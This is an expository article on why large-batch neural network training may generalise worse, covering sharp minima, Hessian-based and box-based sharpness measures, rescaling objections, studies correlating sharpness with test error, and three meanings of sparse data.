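# Full-batch training, sharp minima and sparse data

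## Batch size, sharp minima and three meanings of sparse data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make its errors on a set of examples small. At each step, a program works out how the error would change with each weight, averages the result over some number of examples, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. The number of examples averaged in one step is the batch size, which can range from one to the whole training set. Networks trained with very large batches often do worse on new data than the same networks trained with small ones, even when both fit the training examples equally well. A well-known explanation is that large-batch training ends in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply. Another claim is that large batches do more harm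 when the data are sparse.

A penalty on large batches matters because smaller batches can make training slower. Many processors can handle the examples of one batch at the same time, but the steps have to run one after another, since each starts from the weights that the last one produced. Small batches therefore leave little work to divide, as Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Parallel processors must also pool their results before the weights can be updated. The software that Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* does this once per step, so a larger batch spreads the same communication over more examples. Training runs for language models already last weeks on clusters of thousands of accelerators, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adapting the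 batch size during a run. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) extrapolated from smaller runs that training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion distinct tokens (word pieces) of text could take more than 20 years with small batches.

Engineers already accept that batches above a critical size waste part of the extra computation. Up to that size, they can raise the batch size and the step size together and make the same progress per example. The large-batch gap is the loss in test performance when the same network is trained with a large batch instead of a small one, a separate problem that adding processors does not fix.

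### Gradient descent with and without noise

For n training examples the training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w),

where w is the list of weights and ℓᵢ(w) measures the error on example i. The test loss is the same average over examples that training did not use, and the test loss minus the training loss is the generalisation gap. (Keskar and colleagues apply that name to the large-batch gap, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

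Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses the gradient of the whole average at every step:

w ← w − η ∇L(w).

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full average with the average over a small random sample B of b examples, the mini-batch:

w ← w − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum over the examples in B.

One pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 50, SGD takes 1,000 steps in an epoch and GD takes one. If the two are compared after the same number of epochs, GD has taken a thousandth as many steps and may do worse simply because it has not finished training. Hardly anyone trains networks with GD, but it is the extreme case in which there is no noise from sampling batches.

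That noise is the difference between the mini-batch gradient and the full gradient. It averages out to zero, and its variance falls roughly as 1/b, so a batch 100 times larger has noise about a tenth of the size. For batches drawn without replacement, the exact factor is (n − b)/(b(n − 1)). *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) confirmed this on a linear regression with n = 5,000 examples. The factor is 0.0198 at b = 50, almost exactly 1/50. At b = 2,500 it is half of 1/b, and at b = 5,000 it is zero because the batch is the whole dataset.

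The noise depends on the step size η as much as on the batch size b. Each step adds η times the gradient noise to the weights, which contributes variance proportional to η²/b. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the variance that builds up along the way is proportional to η/b. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, call this ratio the temperature of SGD. Doubling both η and b leaves it unchanged, so enlarging the batch at a fixed step size tests something different from scaling the two together.

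### Curvature and the limit on the step size

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small displacement d raises the loss by approximately ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvectors of H give perpendicular directions, and the total increase is the sum of the increases along each one. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs², so λ is the curvature in that direction.

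Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition and explicitly claims no connection between this quantity and generalisation. Other researchers use other measures, such as the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The choice matters because a minimum can be very sharp by the largest eigenvalue but almost flat in most directions. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains that in trained networks a few eigenvalues are typically far larger than the others, most of which are near zero.

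The step size limits the curvature at which GD can settle. Take a single weight and the loss ½λw², with its minimum at w = 0. The gradient is λw, so one step turns w into

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

With η = 0.1, a starting weight of w = 1 and a curvature of λ = 15, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is −0.5. The weight goes to −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, overshooting zero at every step but getting closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and the weight goes to −1.5, 2.25, −3.375. At a curvature of exactly 20, the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η.

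With many weights, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector direction of a quadratic loss, and the direction with the highest curvature determines whether training is stable. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is about 22 and GD converges. At η = 0.11 the limit is about 18, and GD converges along the shallow direction but its swings along the steep one keep growing.

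In real networks, where the loss is not quadratic, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. The sharpness then hovers at or just above this limit, while the loss keeps falling over long stretches, though unevenly from step to step. They named this regime the edge of stability. For studies of batch size, this means that the sharpness of a full-batch solution depends partly on the step size the experimenter chose. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size in the middle of a run, which raised the limit, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit.

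### Why a flat minimum might generalise better

One argument for preferring flat minima is that the training and test sets are different samples, so their losses have similar shapes but different minima. Suppose the test loss is the training loss moved sideways by a distance s. Weights that minimize the training loss are then a distance s from the minimum of the test loss, which raises the test loss by ½λs², where λ is the curvature. A shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by 1 if the curvature is 200. Bradley and colleagues made the argument precise for many weights and found that the relevant curvature is that of the test loss in the direction of the shift. Nobody knows that direction during training, which is why they favor low curvature in all directions.

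The argument holds only if the shift is about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one, which is not obvious. Suppose instead that the test loss is the training loss, ½λw², plus a constant tilt, −gw. Its minimum lies at g/λ, and the excess test loss at the training minimum is g²/(2λ), which is *smaller* when the curvature is larger. The sideways picture therefore has to be checked against real networks. Bradley and colleagues did this for two image networks, VGG16 and Resnet10, which they trained at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures gave lower curvature in both. As the curvature fell, the shift grew in VGG16, though not by enough to cancel the benefit, and shrank in Resnet10. These results are decent support for the argument, though they cover only two networks.

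The second argument is about description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997), draw a box around a solution within which each weight can vary by up to Δ in either direction while the training error stays below a tolerance. The wider the box, the less precisely the weights need to be specified. Doubling Δ for one weight saves one bit, and the total number of bits is, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δ over all the weights. If the tolerance allows the loss to rise by ε and the curvature is λ, then ½λΔ² = ε, so Δ = √(2ε/λ). A curvature 100 times lower therefore makes Δ ten times larger, which saves about 3.3 bits per weight.

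Fewer bits should help because there are only 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits. When k is small, one of them is unlikely to fit the training data without having caught a real pattern. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't really about the largest eigenvalue. In the version Balsubramani derives, the penalty is the sum of log(1 + cλ) over every eigenvalue λ, where c is a constant, so one very steep direction among a million adds little.

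Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, mention a further reason why flat minima might generalize, which is that they can have larger margins. Changing a classifier's weights moves the boundary between its classes, so if large changes leave every training example on the correct side, the boundary cannot run close to any of them. But flatter solutions did not always generalize better in their experiments. They trained networks on small and large portions of standard image sets and measured how much room each solution had around it before the loss on the small portion rose. The networks trained on little data had the most room but classified new images far worse. Flatness is therefore informative, if at all, only when comparing networks trained on the same examples. Removing data to make a problem sparser changes both flatness and test error, even if the batch size stays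 the same.

### Three kinds of sparse data

Researchers call data sparse for at least three different reasons.

The first meaning is rare features, where each input feature is present in few examples. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 messages and one input per word, which is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 otherwise, with "invoice" in 5,000 messages and "zither" in 20. For a linear model with loss ½(prediction − answer)², the curvature along a word's weight equals the share of messages that contain the word, which is 0.5 for "invoice" and 0.002 for "zither". A rare feature therefore makes the loss *flat* along its weight. The curvature for "invoice" limits η to less than 4, so if the weights did not interact, a full-batch step would remove at most 0.8 per cent of the error in the weight for "zither". SGD with a batch size of 100 takes 100 steps in an epoch. At least 80 of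 those batches do not contain "zither", and the few that do contain it change its weight by comparatively large amounts.

Thin coverage means few examples for the number of dimensions. Suppose every input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each axis is cut in half. In two dimensions this makes four cells, each holding about 250 of 1,000 evenly spread examples. In thirty dimensions it makes more than a billion cells, and nearly every example has a cell to itself. A network can then fit one isolated example, even a mislabeled one, with little effect on its outputs for the others. No feature is rare in this case, since every example has a value on every axis.

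A sparse target depends on only a few of the inputs. Suppose the target is y = 3x₁ − 2x₇ and each example has 1,000 inputs, none of which need be zero. With only 100 examples, infinitely many settings of a linear model's weights fit the data exactly. These settings are called interpolating solutions. One uses only x₁ and x₇, and many others spread small weights over all the inputs. Which one training reaches depends on implicit regularisation, a bias towards some solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than from an added penalty. Sparse targets and thin coverage often occur together, as they do in this example.

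Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their method on a small task with a sparse target. Each point had two coordinates, but its class depended only on whether one of them, x, was above zero. After training on 200 noisy points, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the unavoidable 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained with an added reward for flatness came within 0.25 points of that minimum and gave the irrelevant coordinate a weight of zero. Deliberately searching for flatness helped here, but the experiment did not vary the batch size.

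Scarce data is different from sparse data. It has few distinct examples, which training goes through many times. One of Min's models did best after 20 passes over the same billion tokens of text. Repetition alone does not make data sparse in any of the three senses. Copying every example 20 times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the Hessian and every step of GD also stay the same. But having fewer distinct examples does thin the coverage if the number of dimensions stays the same, so scarce data and thin coverage can overlap. Engineers also call some models sparse, such as the mixture-of-experts networks of Tao and colleagues, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This kind of sparsity is a property of the model and does not depend on the data.

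### The chain of claims

The sharp-minima explanation of why sparse data should make large batches worse combines three claims: large batches lead to sharper minima, sharper minima generalise worse, and sparsity strengthens one or both of these links.

Batch size plausibly affects sharpness through gradient noise. The noise keeps the weights moving, and the same movement raises the loss more where the curvature is high, so SGD is less likely to stay there. According to Huang and Deng, full-batch training drives the sharpness up to 2/η, while mini-batch noise typically keeps it lower at the same step size. Much of the interest in this explanation began when Keskar and colleagues reported both sharper minima and lower test accuracy for large batches on six small networks.

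The link from sharpness to test error is harder to establish, partly because rescaling the weights of some networks changes their sharpness without changing any output. Changing the batch size also alters the noise, the sharpness and usually the number of steps together, so a correlation between sharpness and test error across batch sizes does not establish which of these raised the error. Better evidence comes from changing the sharpness at a fixed batch size, or from closing the large-batch gap in some other way and measuring whether the sharpness fell.

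The claim about sparsity requires the large-batch gap to widen as the data become sparser, and sharpness to be the reason. Showing that GD does badly on sparse data is not enough, because SGD may do just as badly. With the messages, the gap can widen because GD makes slow progress along a flat direction, rather than because of sharpness. A full-batch run that stops too early will have learned almost nothing about "zither", and the rarer the word, the further the run will lag behind SGD on messages where that word matters.

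## Six small networks trained with large and small batches

The experiments that made sharp minima a standard explanation of the large-batch gap are now ten years old. Keskar and colleagues used small networks with common designs and did not aim for record accuracy, so their scores are only of historical interest.

### Accuracy with 256 examples and with a tenth of the dataset

Two of the six networks were fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 training images. The other classified about 721,000 short frames of recorded speech from the TIMIT dataset into 1,973 classes. The remaining four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. A shallow one and a deep one were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs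 in 10 classes. A matching pair was trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes.

Keskar and colleagues trained each network with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. The small batch had 256 examples. The large batch was a tenth of the training set, which comes to 6,000 digits, 5,000 photographs or about 72,000 speech frames. They repeated every run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving, so a fixed limit on epochs did not cut the large-batch runs short.

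The table gives average test accuracies, along with values of a sharpness measure that the next part explains.

| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
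| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large-batch training gave lower test accuracy on all six networks, by 0.22 to 5.27 percentage points. On five of them, training accuracy was above 99 per cent for both batch sizes. On the sixth, trained on TIMIT, the large-batch runs averaged 98.35 per cent and varied by about two points, while the small-batch runs averaged 99.99 per cent. Part of the test gap on TIMIT may therefore come from incomplete training.

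Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain these results. When a network trains too long and starts to memorize quirks of its training examples, its test accuracy peaks and then falls. The large-batch runs showed no such peak, so stopping them earlier would not have helped.

### Measuring sharpness with a box

Computing the eigenvalues of the Hessian was too expensive for these networks, so Keskar and colleagues used a substitute. They drew a small box around each solution w and searched inside it for the highest training loss. Their measure is

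sharpness = 100 × (max L(w + d) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)),

where the displacement d can change each weight wᵢ by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 can move by up to 0.0015.

The values are easier to interpret when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because L(w) is then close to zero. The deep CIFAR-100 network scored 421.84 after large-batch training, so the highest loss in the box was about 4.2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class, and guessing evenly among 100 classes would give 4.6. Changing every weight by about a thousandth was therefore enough to make the network's loss almost as high as that of guessing. After small-batch training, the highest loss in the box was only about 0.13.

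The box is larger than it sounds, though. If a million weights each move by 0.001, the total distance is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. The search also stopped after ten iterations, so the true maxima could be higher than the reported ones.

The measure only partly reflects curvature, so it is related to the largest eigenvalue but is not a substitute for it. Near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so halving ε should cut the measure to about a quarter. For the large-batch solution of the deep CIFAR-100 network, it fell from 421.84 to 109.35, which is close to a quarter. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, it fell only from 258.75 to 105.11.

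Keskar and colleagues repeated the search in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space, in case the high losses lay in only a tiny part of the box. The large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. They also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the directions and was fairly flat in most others.

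The sharpness measure has a weakness here because all six networks use batch normalization. This rescales the signals inside a network, so tripling a layer's weights can leave its outputs unchanged while reducing the curvature of the loss to a ninth. Small-batch training moved the weights much farther from their starting point. If it also made them larger than large-batch training did, some of the difference in sharpness reflects only the scale of the weights.

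### Lines between solutions, batch-size thresholds and warm starts

Plots of the loss along a line between two solutions gave a more direct comparison. If w_S is the small-batch solution and w_L the large-batch one, the points on the line are

αw_L + (1 − α)w_S,

so α = 0 gives the first and α = 1 the second. Keskar and colleagues let α run from −1 to 2 to see beyond both ends. The loss rose much more abruptly around α = 1, and it did so again along a curved path between the two solutions.

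The small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as the large-batch ones. Keskar and colleagues took this to support the idea that large-batch training converges to a nearby minimum while small-batch training explores. But a run with more steps also has more chances to move. In *plot_parametric_plot.py*, a script for redrawing the line plots, both networks start from the same weights and train for 20 epochs with Adam's default settings, which means 3,920 steps with batches of 256 and 200 with batches of 5,000. The runs behind the table were not limited to 20 epochs.

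Next, Keskar and colleagues trained two of the networks for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes. Test accuracy dropped sharply once the batch passed about 15,000 on TIMIT and about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network, or 1 to 2 per cent of each training set. Sharpness rose with batch size up to about those points and more slowly after them. This fits the sharp-minima explanation a little awkwardly, because if sharpness directly caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen most where sharpness was rising fastest.

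The warm-start experiment is the most informative of the set. Keskar and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs with a batch size of 256 and saved its weights after every epoch. They then started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each checkpoint. Runs from the first few checkpoints ended in sharp solutions and gained no accuracy, while runs from later ones ended in flatter solutions and did better on the test set. So large-batch training can reach a good solution, and stay there, if it starts close enough. The experiment shows that the harm from large batches occurs early in training, but it does not separate the effect of flatness from the other effects of the initial small-batch training.

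### Noise as a way out of sharp basins

To explain these results, Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins. A basin is a region of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum. Suppose that with a batch of 256, the noise typically carries a weight 0.1 away from the bottom of its basin. With a batch of 5,000 and the same step size, the noise is √(5,000/256), or about 4.4, times smaller, so the weight moves only about 0.02 away. In this simplified picture, a narrow basin with walls 0.05 from the bottom traps the large-batch run but not the small-batch run, and a wide basin with walls 0.5 from the bottom traps both. Small-batch training therefore keeps moving until it reaches a wide basin, while large-batch training stays in the first one it enters.

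The thresholds and the warm starts both fit this account, but neither shows an escape happening. Keskar and colleagues also tracked sharpness during single runs on TIMIT and CIFAR-10. Sharpness started at similar values for both batch sizes. As the loss fell, it rose rapidly in the large-batch run, while in the small-batch run it stayed roughly level and then declined. The small-batch run seems to have avoided the very sharp regions rather than entered and then escaped them.

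Training with the large batch also involved noise. With 5,000 photographs per batch, the noise was about a fifth as large as with 256, so the experiments compare more noise with less and do not include full-batch gradient descent. *Stochastic Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, a conference talk (Nocedal, 2017), can obscure this because it presented the same results under the heading of the "batch method" and, in one plot, labelled the large-batch result a full-gradient solution.

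In his talk and slides, Nocedal treated the main points of dispute as open: why large batches converge to sharp minima, how common sharp and flat minima are, and whether the network's architecture is responsible. He favored methods that start noisy and gradually become more accurate, which the warm-start results would support.

### Repairs that left the minima sharp

If sharpness causes the large-batch gap, a change to training that closes the gap should also make the minima flatter. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness after each attempt to improve large-batch training, so the data in their appendix can be used to check this.

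One repair, which they called conservative training, gets more use out of each batch by taking three Adam steps on it before moving to the next. These steps minimize the batch loss plus a small penalty for moving far from the current weights. The table shows the large-batch gap, in percentage points, and the sharpness of the large-batch solutions before and after this change.

| Network and dataset | Gap before | Gap after | Sharpness before | Sharpness after |
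|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.22 | −0.09 | 205 | 232 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 4.57 | 2.08 | 311 | 928 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2.78 | 1.63 | 707 | 520 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 0.75 | 925 | 632 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 3.13 | 3.60 | 259 | 338 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 5.27 | 0.57 | 422 | 355 |

On the deep CIFAR-100 network, nearly the whole gap disappeared, but the solution was still about 28 times as sharp as the small-batch one. On TIMIT, accuracy rose by 2.5 points while sharpness tripled. These two results are hard to reconcile with sharpness as the main cause of the gap. A simpler explanation is that the large-batch runs needed more updates, since conservative training takes three per batch instead of one. Better tuning of large-batch training became its own line of research in 2017 with *Train longer, generalize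 better*.

The results of data augmentation are more mixed. Keskar and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training photographs to give the networks more varied examples. When both batch sizes used augmentation, the gap on the shallow CIFAR-10 network shrank from 2.78 to 1.13 points, and on the deep one the large batch did slightly better. Sharpness did fall this time, by between a third and two thirds across the four image networks. But the large-batch solution of the deep CIFAR-10 network still had a sharpness of 469, compared with less than 9 for the small-batch solution without augmentation. Augmentation also changes the training loss, so the sharpness values before and after are not strictly comparable.

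Two other attempted fixes, adversarial training and stability training, changed neither the accuracy nor the sharpness, so they don't show whether one causes the other. A better test would be to keep the large batch and directly minimize the maximum loss in the neighborhood of the weights. Keskar and colleagues considered this but found that each step would require too much computation.

All these comparisons depend on the box measure. Anyone who rejects it because the scale of the weights distorts it can dismiss the awkward results of the repairs, but would also have to dismiss the main finding that large-batch training reaches sharper minima.

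### One connected basin

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, confirmed one part of the result and challenged another. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST digits with batches of 10 and of 512, using the same step size and number of steps for both, and calculated the eigenvalues of the Hessian itself. Training with the large batch again ended with larger top eigenvalues. In this small test, at least, neither the step count nor the box measure can explain the difference.

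They challenged the idea of separate basins. They pointed out that the Hessian of a trained network is approximately a sum of simple matrices, one for each training example, each adding curvature in only one direction if the network has a single output. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, at least 950,000 directions would then be almost flat. With so many flat directions, two solutions may be connected even if they look like the bottoms of different valleys.

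To test this, Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 1,000 for 25,000 steps. They then switched to a batch of 32 and continued for another 25,000 steps at the same step size. The loss jumped at the switch, as if the weights were leaving a basin, and test accuracy eventually settled about one percentage point higher. But the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the large-batch and small-batch solutions, so they concluded that both were in the same basin. In their interpretation, the extra noise first pushed the weights up the basin's steep walls, which raised the loss, and the weights then settled farther inside the basin.

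Starting the second stage where the first had ended made a connection easier to find. Sagun and colleagues had a good reason to do this, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections moves a network to a different place in weight space without changing its outputs. A barrier between two separately trained networks can therefore result merely from the order of their hidden units. Still, the experiment used only one network, and its small-batch solution had been trained for twice as many steps. It shows that a better and apparently flatter solution can exist with no barrier between it and the large-batch solution, but not that small- and large-batch solutions are always connected.

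This weakens the escape explanation more than it weakens the link between batch size and sharpness. Noise could move the weights towards flatter parts of one large region without making them escape a minimum. Later theory, such as *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), attributes the lower sharpness of small-batch training to a stabilizing effect of the noise.

### Fewer photographs per class

None of these experiments was designed to vary sparsity. The closest to a test is the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, for which Keskar and colleagues used the same two networks and changed only the number of outputs. With CIFAR-100, a network has to learn each class from 500 training photographs instead of 5,000. This isn't strictly thin coverage, because the total number of examples and the number of input dimensions are the same for both datasets.

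The large-batch gap was wider on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. It grew from 2.78 to 3.13 points for the shallow network and from 1.98 to 5.27 for the deep one. But the large-batch solutions were less sharp on CIFAR-100. Their sharpness fell from 707 to 259 for the shallow network and from 925 to 422 for the deep one. The ratio of large-batch to small-batch sharpness also fell, by about two thirds in both networks.

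The gap between the small and large batches is wider on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but not as a proportion of the small batch's errors. CIFAR-100 is harder, so both batch sizes make more errors on it. On CIFAR-10 the large batch increased the number of test errors by 14 per cent in the shallow network and 18 per cent in the deep one. On CIFAR-100 the increases were 6 and 14 per cent. By this measure, having fewer photographs per class did not make the large batch more harmful.

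## Whether sharpness predicts test error

In the experiments of Keskar and colleagues, the large-batch networks were both sharper and less accurate. Within a year, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that sharpness depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write down a network's weights, so the correlation means little.

### Sharpening a network without changing it

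Their construction uses the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input by a positive number α therefore multiplies the output by α. So in a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α doesn't change the network's output for any input.

The smallest case has one unit and two weights, u and v. It computes v·max(0, ux), and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. For positive weights, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair with uv = 1 fits the example exactly. At any such pair, the Hessian has rows (v², uv) and (uv, u²) and eigenvalues 0 and u² + v².

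With u = v = 1, the sharpness is 2. Rescaling by α = 10 gives u = 10 and v = 0.1, which raises the sharpness to 100.01. With α = 100, it is just over 10,000. All three networks return any positive input unchanged, so they have the same test error.

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, provided the Hessian there is not zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once, so measuring more than the largest one does not solve the problem. If one network generalizes better than another, some rescaled copy of the better network generalizes just as well as the original but is sharper than the worse network.

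The box measure has the same weakness, even though the box grows with the weights. With ε = 0.001 and u = v = 1, the highest loss in the box is 0.000008, which gives a measure of 0.0008. With u = 0.001 and v = 1,000, the box is wide enough for u to double, and the measure is about 50. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region fails for a different reason. The region around the curve uv = 1 narrows as it stretches outwards, but its area is infinite, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

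### What training does to the scale of the weights

One reply is that the starting point and step size affect which rescaling training reaches. In the one-unit example, gradient descent with very small steps changes u² and v² at the same rate, so u² − v² stays constant. A run that starts at u = v = 0.1 therefore ends near u = v = 1, the flattest solution. Larger steps rule out the sharpest solutions. At a step size of 0.1, the stability limit on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle at u = 10 and v = 0.1, where the sharpness is above that limit.

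Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, pushes the same way. Here it penalizes u² + v², which equals the sharpness at any solution. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that it may also keep the scales of the layers balanced in larger networks. Dinh and colleagues objected to using flatness as an explanation without saying how the weights are scaled, but they did not dispute that the flatter solutions found by ordinary training had tended to generalize better.

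The objection still matters in practice. Balsubramani rescaled a trained image network and measured the logarithm of the product of its leading Hessian eigenvalues. Rescaling changed this value by up to 99, compared with a range of 241 across 12 networks trained with different optimizers. Scale alone could therefore account for a large part of such a range.

One remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size. If u grows by a fraction a and v by a fraction b, the output for an input of 1 becomes uv(1 + a)(1 + b), so u and v affect it only through their product. The largest eigenvalue of the curvature with respect to a and b is 2u²v², which is 2 at every solution. Researchers call this measure adaptive sharpness. It is unaffected by rescaling between layers, but scaling up all the outputs of a classifier that already gets every training example right still lowers it. One can correct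 for this by dividing the outputs by their spread before measuring sharpness.

A sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling avoids one objection, but it may still predict test error poorly. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) connected sharpness to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on the test loss of a network with random noise added to its weights. The guarantee is better for solutions that tolerate more noise and for solutions closer to a guess fixed before training. For realistic networks, though, it may be uninformative. Balsubramani calculated that for 1.47 million weights and 50,000 images, the simplest bound of this kind is informative only if the curvature is almost equal in all directions, which is far from true of trained networks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether sharpness predicts test error.

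### Thousands of networks, ranked by sharpness

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different training settings and tested over 40 measures on them. They scored each measure with a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which checks for every pair of networks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The score is 1 if it always does, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it does half the time.

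Measures based on sharpness did best overall. But two that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398, and leaving out weight size made little difference. A score of 0.4 means the measure orders 70 per cent of pairs of networks correctly, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to judge a single network.

An average score can also hide complete failures. A measure that ranks networks perfectly in three situations and exactly backwards in a fourth still averages 0.5. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should predict well in every situation it covers. When the researchers changed one setting at a time, they found that most measures, though not all, reliably tracked the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably tracked changes in the width and depth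 of the network.

The early evidence came mostly from convolutional networks on small image sets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, mainly transformers, the architecture used in language models and many image classifiers. Across 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.

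The paper also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any of the language tests.

Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, most of them trained further on ImageNet, the flatter networks did consistently worse on drawings and other unfamiliar kinds of image. This is probably because larger training steps gave flatter networks but also damaged general features that CLIP had learned from a much bigger dataset.

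Andriushchenko and colleagues then went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness on those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among convolutional networks that used the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the outputs.

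These results help explain why sharpness looked like a better predictor of test error in earlier studies. Sharpness closely tracked step size in both types of network. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that when a large step size helps, it does so mainly through gradient noise, which also depends on batch size. Studies that vary step size, batch size and momentum may therefore be confirming one trend several times rather than finding independent evidence that flatness matters.

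### When the target is sparse

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a linear model simple enough to show which kind of flatness should matter. Each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, much like the single ReLU unit. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the perturbations are suitably scaled to the weights, the average rise in loss around a solution is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst rise to the largest |βᵢ|.

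These two measures can rank the same solutions in opposite order. Suppose one solution has a single coefficient of 1 and another has ten coefficients of 0.2. The sums are 1 and 2, so the first solution is flatter on average. The largest coefficients are 1 and 0.2, so the second is flatter in the worst case. A small sum is the better sign of low test error if the true answer depends on few inputs, while a small maximum is better if it depends a little on every input.

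Across 200 such models, each with 200 inputs of which 90 per cent were irrelevant, the average measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. The sparse target made this measure of flatness informative, but not the largest eigenvalue, which the step size limits. These runs varied the step size and the starting weights, so they do not show whether large batches do more harm when the target is sparse.

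### Newer measures

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, proposed looking at how unevenly the curvature is spread. For one layer, divide each Hessian eigenvalue by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ. For an order α other than 1 (unrelated to the rescaling factor above), the measure is

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α.

With α = 2 and four equal eigenvalues, the measure is log 0.25, or about −1.39. With eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is about −0.06, which counts as sharper. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so neither their shares of the total nor the measure changes.

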